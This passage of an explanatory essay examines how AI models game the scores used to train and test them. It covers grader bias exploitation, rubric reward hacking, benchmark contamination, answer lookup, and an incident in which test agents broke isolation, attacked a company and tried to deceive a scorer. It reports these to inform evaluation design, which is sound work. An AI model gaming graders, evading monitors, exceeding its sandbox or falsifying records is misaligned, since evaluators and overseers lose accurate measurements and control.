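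Much of this evidence comes from a few cases, and dates would be the most useful addition. For each flaw in a criterion, evaluators could record when they disclosed the part containing it, when subjects first exploited the flaw, when someone reported it, and when the repair took effect. Anderson proposes studying programs that have split into an open and a closed version, because both start with the same code. But dated records would omit any flaw that someone exploited and nobody reported, and secrecy probably makes such flaws more common.

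An experiment with planted mistakes would avoid that gap. An organisation building a new test could write two similar marking programs, plant 100 mistakes in each, and run a trial in which the scores have no outside consequences. Participants would see the first program but only the verdicts of the second. Half would earn money for each mistake they reported, and half for the marks they gained by any means the test allowed. The difference between the shares of mistakes reported under the two programs would have a standard error of at most about 7 percentage points. The organisation would also know whether the first person to find each mistake was paid to report it or to use it. A trial of a few weeks would still understate what a bank or an AI company can find with years to look and far more money at stake.

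## What changes when the subject is an AI model?

Households and banks learn a criterion when someone publishes it, leaks it or works it out from past verdicts. An AI model can also learn one from its training. Its developer may use the score as a training reward, or train the model on web text that happens to include the test. Some models can also run programs and search the web during a test, so they can look for the answers or for how the grader works.

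*Reward hacking* is when an AI system games the score people use to train or test it. It can happen without *contamination*, which is when the training data includes test items or answers, because a model can exploit mistakes in a grader that the company has kept private.

### How a score discloses its rule

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot with a secret rule that gives one point to any answer containing a bulleted list and nothing to other answers. In one common method, the chatbot writes 16 answers to the same question. A program scores them and works out how each compares with the rest:

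advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.

If 4 of the 16 answers contain a list, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each answer with a list has an advantage of +1.73, and each answer without one has −0.58. The program adjusts the chatbot to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. After enough rounds, nearly every answer will contain a list, even though the chatbot was never given the rule.

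The contestant with the 4,000-question test had to come up with the idea of changing one answer at a time. Training does something similar automatically, and the developer wants it to, because that is how the model improves. A developer who trains a model on scores from a private rule therefore discloses the rule to the model being scored.

A model in training can quickly learn to exploit a secret flaw in its grader. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automated graders, describes an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in an AI grader. The models began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps, where a step is one round of answers, scores and adjustments. They took longer to exploit biases that had less to do with the task, and they never exploited the other two. So a secret flaw can go unexploited throughout training, especially if ordinary answers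 rarely trigger it, but an evaluator can't count on that.

### Training on written rubrics

Many questions, such as what to do about a persistent cough, have no single right answer that a program could check. Developers often score answers to these questions with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "says when to see a doctor". An AI grader decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is those criteria's share of the total weight. The model in training receives the question but not the rubric.

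In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and science questions, using either a cheap grader or a more accurate one. A panel of three stronger AI models from different companies then marked its answers by the same rubrics, but the researchers didn't use the panel's marks in training.

With the weaker grader, the training score rose steeply, while the panel's score rose much less and levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria that the grader had newly begun to credit. Early in the medical training, the three panel members unanimously rejected 39 per cent of these credits, and by the end they rejected 65 per cent. In science, the share rose from 63 to 75 per cent. With the better grader, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent, with no upward trend. The most common mistake was crediting an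 answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements.

Larger models behaved much the same. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical training with two models of up to 32 billion parameters, the share of wrong credits rose by about as much as it had with 7 billion. Gao and colleagues had also found that a language model overshot no further than one a fifth of its size.

Mahmoud and colleagues also measured how much of a rubric a model has absorbed. They show the model the rubric, let it write an answer, and compare how likely it is to write that answer with and without the rubric. As the difference shrinks, the model behaves more as if it had the rubric in front of it. In every run, this measure closely tracked the panel's marks (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). With the cheap grader, it stopped improving partway through training, though the training score kept rising. One plausible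 reading is that the model had learned what it could from the rubric and was now learning the grader's mistakes. If so, feedback gives the model something close to the grader's code, as well as the features and weights.

A better grader can't make up for a rubric that leaves out important things. *Checking the Checkers* reports that after a model was trained with the accurate grader, AI judges with the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent of prompts. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most of the criteria rewarded an answer for including something, which would encourage a model to include more, though Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence for this explanation as correlational.

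Rubric training doesn't always have this effect. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) compares models trained with and without a rubric. Those trained with one did slightly better in every comparison, even when scored by two judges who never saw the rubric. One judge's average score rose from 0.637 to 0.648 on a scale from 0 to 1. The quality of the rubric probably explains some of the disagreement between studies. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which rubrics written using reference answers produced a score of 35.9 on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, compared with 32.0 for rubrics written without them.

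#### Rewarding a random part of the rubric

A developer can also publish a rubric without telling the model which of its criteria will count. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) left out a random 30 or 50 per cent of the criteria at each training step. They used the same selection for all 16 answers to a question, so the answers remained comparable. They checked the results with a stronger judge, which costs about 20 times as much as the training judge, so developers seldom use such judges for training.

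The stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the full science rubrics peaked at 67.5 per cent and then fell to about 46 by step 600. Training on rubrics with randomly omitted criteria limited the fall to about 53. The benefit was smaller in medicine, where leaving out half the criteria raised the average score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 per cent. The smallest model gained nothing in medicine at that setting.

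Randomly omitting criteria keeps their average rewards in the same proportion, just as the health ministry's coin toss left the hospital manager's average bonus unchanged. The manager spread her effort because she disliked risk, but a training program isn't averse to risk, so the benefit must have another cause. Yang and colleagues suggest that the omissions add the most noise to answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion, which makes those answers harder to reinforce. They present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

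Dropping a criterion at random doesn't remove the reward for a feature if other criteria still reward it. If three criteria all reward a tidy layout, and each independently has a one-in-two chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues got better results when they grouped similar criteria and dropped each group as a whole.

### Test items in the training data

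Contamination was already a worry when models were much weaker. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) studied GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems. They had people write 1,205 similar problems, called GSM1k, and checked that the new set was about as hard. People solved an average of 4.1 of the old problems and 4.4 of the new ones in 15 minutes.

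The worst-affected models did up to 8 per cent worse on the new problems. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to show a larger drop, which suggests that they had partly memorised those problems. The leading models of the time did almost as well on the new problems as on the old ones. Their developers may have cleaned the training data more carefully, but Zhang and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation. In the Mistral family, only the largest model showed no drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The researchers think a strong enough model learns to do the arithmetic even if it has also seen the answers.

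By late 2026, some models could recite whole tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examines four base models, which have been trained on a large amount of text but not trained further to follow instructions. Each model received some solved examples and one test question, and could keep writing after its answer. Some went on to write out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. A question counted as leaked only if its full text matched, ignoring capitals and spacing. In the last column of the table, every leaked question is counted as wrong.

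| Base model | GSM8K questions recited with answers | Average on 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.8% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 5.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 4.4% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 80.1% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last, which is strong evidence that its training data contained the tests. But the last column doesn't estimate how well it would do on new questions. On GSM8K, its score falls from 91.2 to 17.2 per cent when the leaked questions count as wrong. Those figures imply that it answered about 92 per cent of the leaked questions correctly, and about 86 per cent of the rest. Only new questions could show whether it had memorised the rest too, undetected by the test for leaks, or can do school arithmetic anyway, as Zhang and colleagues found with the stronger models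 of 2024.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also compares two finished models' scores on 89 programming tasks with their scores on altered versions that had different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8 to 62.5 per cent, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8 to 68.0. These drops are larger than any that Zhang and colleagues found, but their cause is less clear. The altered tasks were not written from scratch, and those with changed requirements may be harder, as Recht and colleagues' new pictures were.

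More specific evidence comes from rules that a model could not have inferred from the task. One task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and gave no vocal ranges. When researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden tests checked. An AI judge found hidden rules of this kind in Kimi K3.1 Pro's lists for 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for the model's predecessor. During ordinary work on 63 tasks, the judge found them in 9 tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 1 for the predecessor. Although the evaluator had kept the tests out of the instructions, the model may have learned the rules from test files in its training data or from feedback while practising on the same tasks.

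### Texts about tests and cheating

A text can affect a model's behaviour without containing any test items. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2025) reported an experiment with two sets of invented documents. One set described a world in which Anthropic's model, Claude, always games its rewards when it can, and the other a world in which it never does. Both sets discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it.

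The researchers gave the models tasks that tempted them to exaggerate or mislead, such as writing a glowing review of a phone. The largest model gamed 4.7 per cent of these tasks before training on any documents. Training on the first set raised the figure to 9.1 per cent, while training on the second set instead lowered it to 3.5 per cent. Another model started at 4.1 per cent and went to 7.2 or 2.9 per cent, depending on the set. Some of the other models did not follow this pattern, and some of the criteria were vague, such as whether the language was pretentious. A rarer and more blatant form of cheating, in which a model tried to replace the program that tested its code, rose from 0.02 to 0.09 per cent of cases.

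Hu and colleagues then gave the models training closer to that of a commercial model. This removed nearly all of the increase in the worst behaviour, including the attempts to replace the testing program. Some milder effects remained but were much weaker.

*Consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for secrecy on the grounds that publishing descriptions of how AI could go wrong may make later models more likely to behave that way. The experiment gives this argument only limited support. The larger set of documents came to about 150 million tokens, roughly the length of a thousand long books, and the models read it at the end of their first training, where it would have the most effect. Documents describing an honest Claude reduced gaming, so the effect depends on what people publish, and publishing nothing would remove the helpful texts along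 with the harmful ones. The documents also described what Claude is like, not how any particular grader works, so they may have changed how inclined the models were to game a score without teaching them the criterion. Hu and colleagues do warn that future models may learn more from fewer texts.

### Looking for answers during the test

Removing a test from the training data doesn't help if the model can find it on the web. BrowseComp is a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online. Anthropic corrected its published BrowseComp results for Claude Opus 4.6 after an improved check flagged 11 solutions as unintended in a run that used several agents. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those problems again, the system still solved 8 of the 11. The score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent.

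Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a much larger effect on SWE-bench Pro, whose problems come from bugs that programmers have already fixed. Jain works at Cursor, which sells AI programming tools, and used an AI agent to audit how models had reached their solutions. Of the problems that Claude Opus 4.8 solved at its highest setting, the agent classed 63 per cent as solved by retrieving the known fix. The model's scores dropped sharply once Cursor restricted access to the web and the project's history. This is a vendor's own measurement, and a model that looks up a fix might also have been able to work it out, as the BrowseComp reruns show.

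Agents can go further and investigate the grader. In July 2026, OpenAI ran agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. It had meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

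Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had a way to produce passing answers without doing the tasks. But they inferred from the benchmark's published paper that the scorer would also read the record of each run and reject answers obtained improperly, so they put much of their effort into getting past that check by deception. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check, so the easy method would have worked.

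The agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually ones whose tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. Such an agent fails whether it is honest or the scorer catches it cheating. Like a household that risks only being refused a benefit, it has nothing to lose by cheating, so cheating is the better choice unless detection is certain.

The investigation had limits. METR relied heavily on AI tools to read about 1,300 very long records, though it describes these tools as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The agents had also made false entries in about 7 per cent of the records, though METR saw only small-scale falsification.

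### What cheating does to a measurement

METR usually summarises a model's ability as a *time horizon*, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It counted it as cheating when the model tried to score better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. In some cases, the model had obtained information about a task's hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up.

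| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, and the top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work.

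Suppose a test has ten long tasks, and the model solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 50 per cent if the evaluator leaves those four tasks out. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50 per cent, so the scoring rule decides whether tasks of this length lie above or below it. Leaving attempts out also discards data on long tasks, where data is scarcest, and METR was left with none for several of its long tasks.

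With each method, evaluators have to assume something about what the model would have done if it couldn't cheat. If they count cheating as failure, they assume it would have failed every time, but Claude solved 8 of the 11 BrowseComp problems again after Anthropic removed the leaks. Rerunning the tasks with the loophole closed is the most informative option, though long tasks are expensive to repeat and a resourceful model may find another loophole.

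When its own test became unreliable, METR, an outside evaluator, had to judge GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities partly from other benchmark results supplied by OpenAI, the model's developer. It concluded from those results and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond others in software and research.

### How evaluators can respond

#### New or private items

New and private test items both support the third position, which is to publish the scoring rule but hide which items will be used. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of language and translation skills, has a public leaderboard and a private test set, from which its makers release only sample items. They acknowledge that this makes the results harder for outsiders to reproduce. Zhang and colleagues limited this drawback by publishing their evaluation code and 50 sample problems, and promising to release the full set by June 2025, or sooner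 if three open models of different origins reached 95 per cent.

To test commercial models, though, Zhang and colleagues had to send the problems to the companies' servers. They thought the companies were unlikely to train on these problems, but kept a few others unused in case that happened. Private items also stop being private if the model can access the hidden tests while it works.

#### Several independent graders

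Suppose each of three graders wrongly accepts 10 per cent of bad answers. If their mistakes are independent, all three accept only 1 bad answer in 1,000. If all three share half of their mistakes, they all accept at least 50 in 1,000. AI graders seem to share some weaknesses. *Checking the Checkers* describes models trained against judges that reason before they decide. These models learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge meant to catch such gaming.

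People can provide a more independent check. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the automatic tests in a programming benchmark with the judgement of software maintainers, who would have rejected many of the fixes that passed. METR does not regard this as evidence of a basic limit on what the models can do, since the models did not get comments and a chance to try again, as a person normally would.

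An extra grader has to stay out of training, but it need not be secret. Mahmoud and colleagues named the three models on their panel, and the panel's marks were still informative because nobody had trained on them. If a developer started training against a known panel, an evaluator could publish a longer list of graders and draw a few from it for each test. Using more graders therefore fits best with publishing the scoring rule but not which graders were drawn.

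#### Outside scrutiny

Publishing the methods supports the second position. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* was able to document the recited questions because anyone can download the four base models and the tests. Its researchers were also able to repeat two earlier audits, and they got similar results. Outside readers might have found ExploitGym's impossible tasks before the agents did, although errors in other public benchmarks went unnoticed for a long time.

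The agents also got their idea of the scorer from ExploitGym's paper, but that is a weak reason to have kept the description secret. It discouraged them from using a method that would have worked, and they went looking for the scorer's details because those were hidden. A published rule would have been more useful if OpenAI had implemented the check, repaired the impossible tasks and confined the agents to the test. As with other flaws awaiting repair, the case for secrecy is strongest while a known loophole is still open, and the evaluator can tell outside reviewers about it in confidence.

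Methods for detecting misbehaviour can also become less reliable if models are trained against them. METR considers it good practice that OpenAI does not train its models on their written reasoning, since that could teach them to conceal their intentions. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR would want to know whether the model had stopped misbehaving or had learned to avoid detection. It says outsiders can't find out without deep access to the developer's internal systems.
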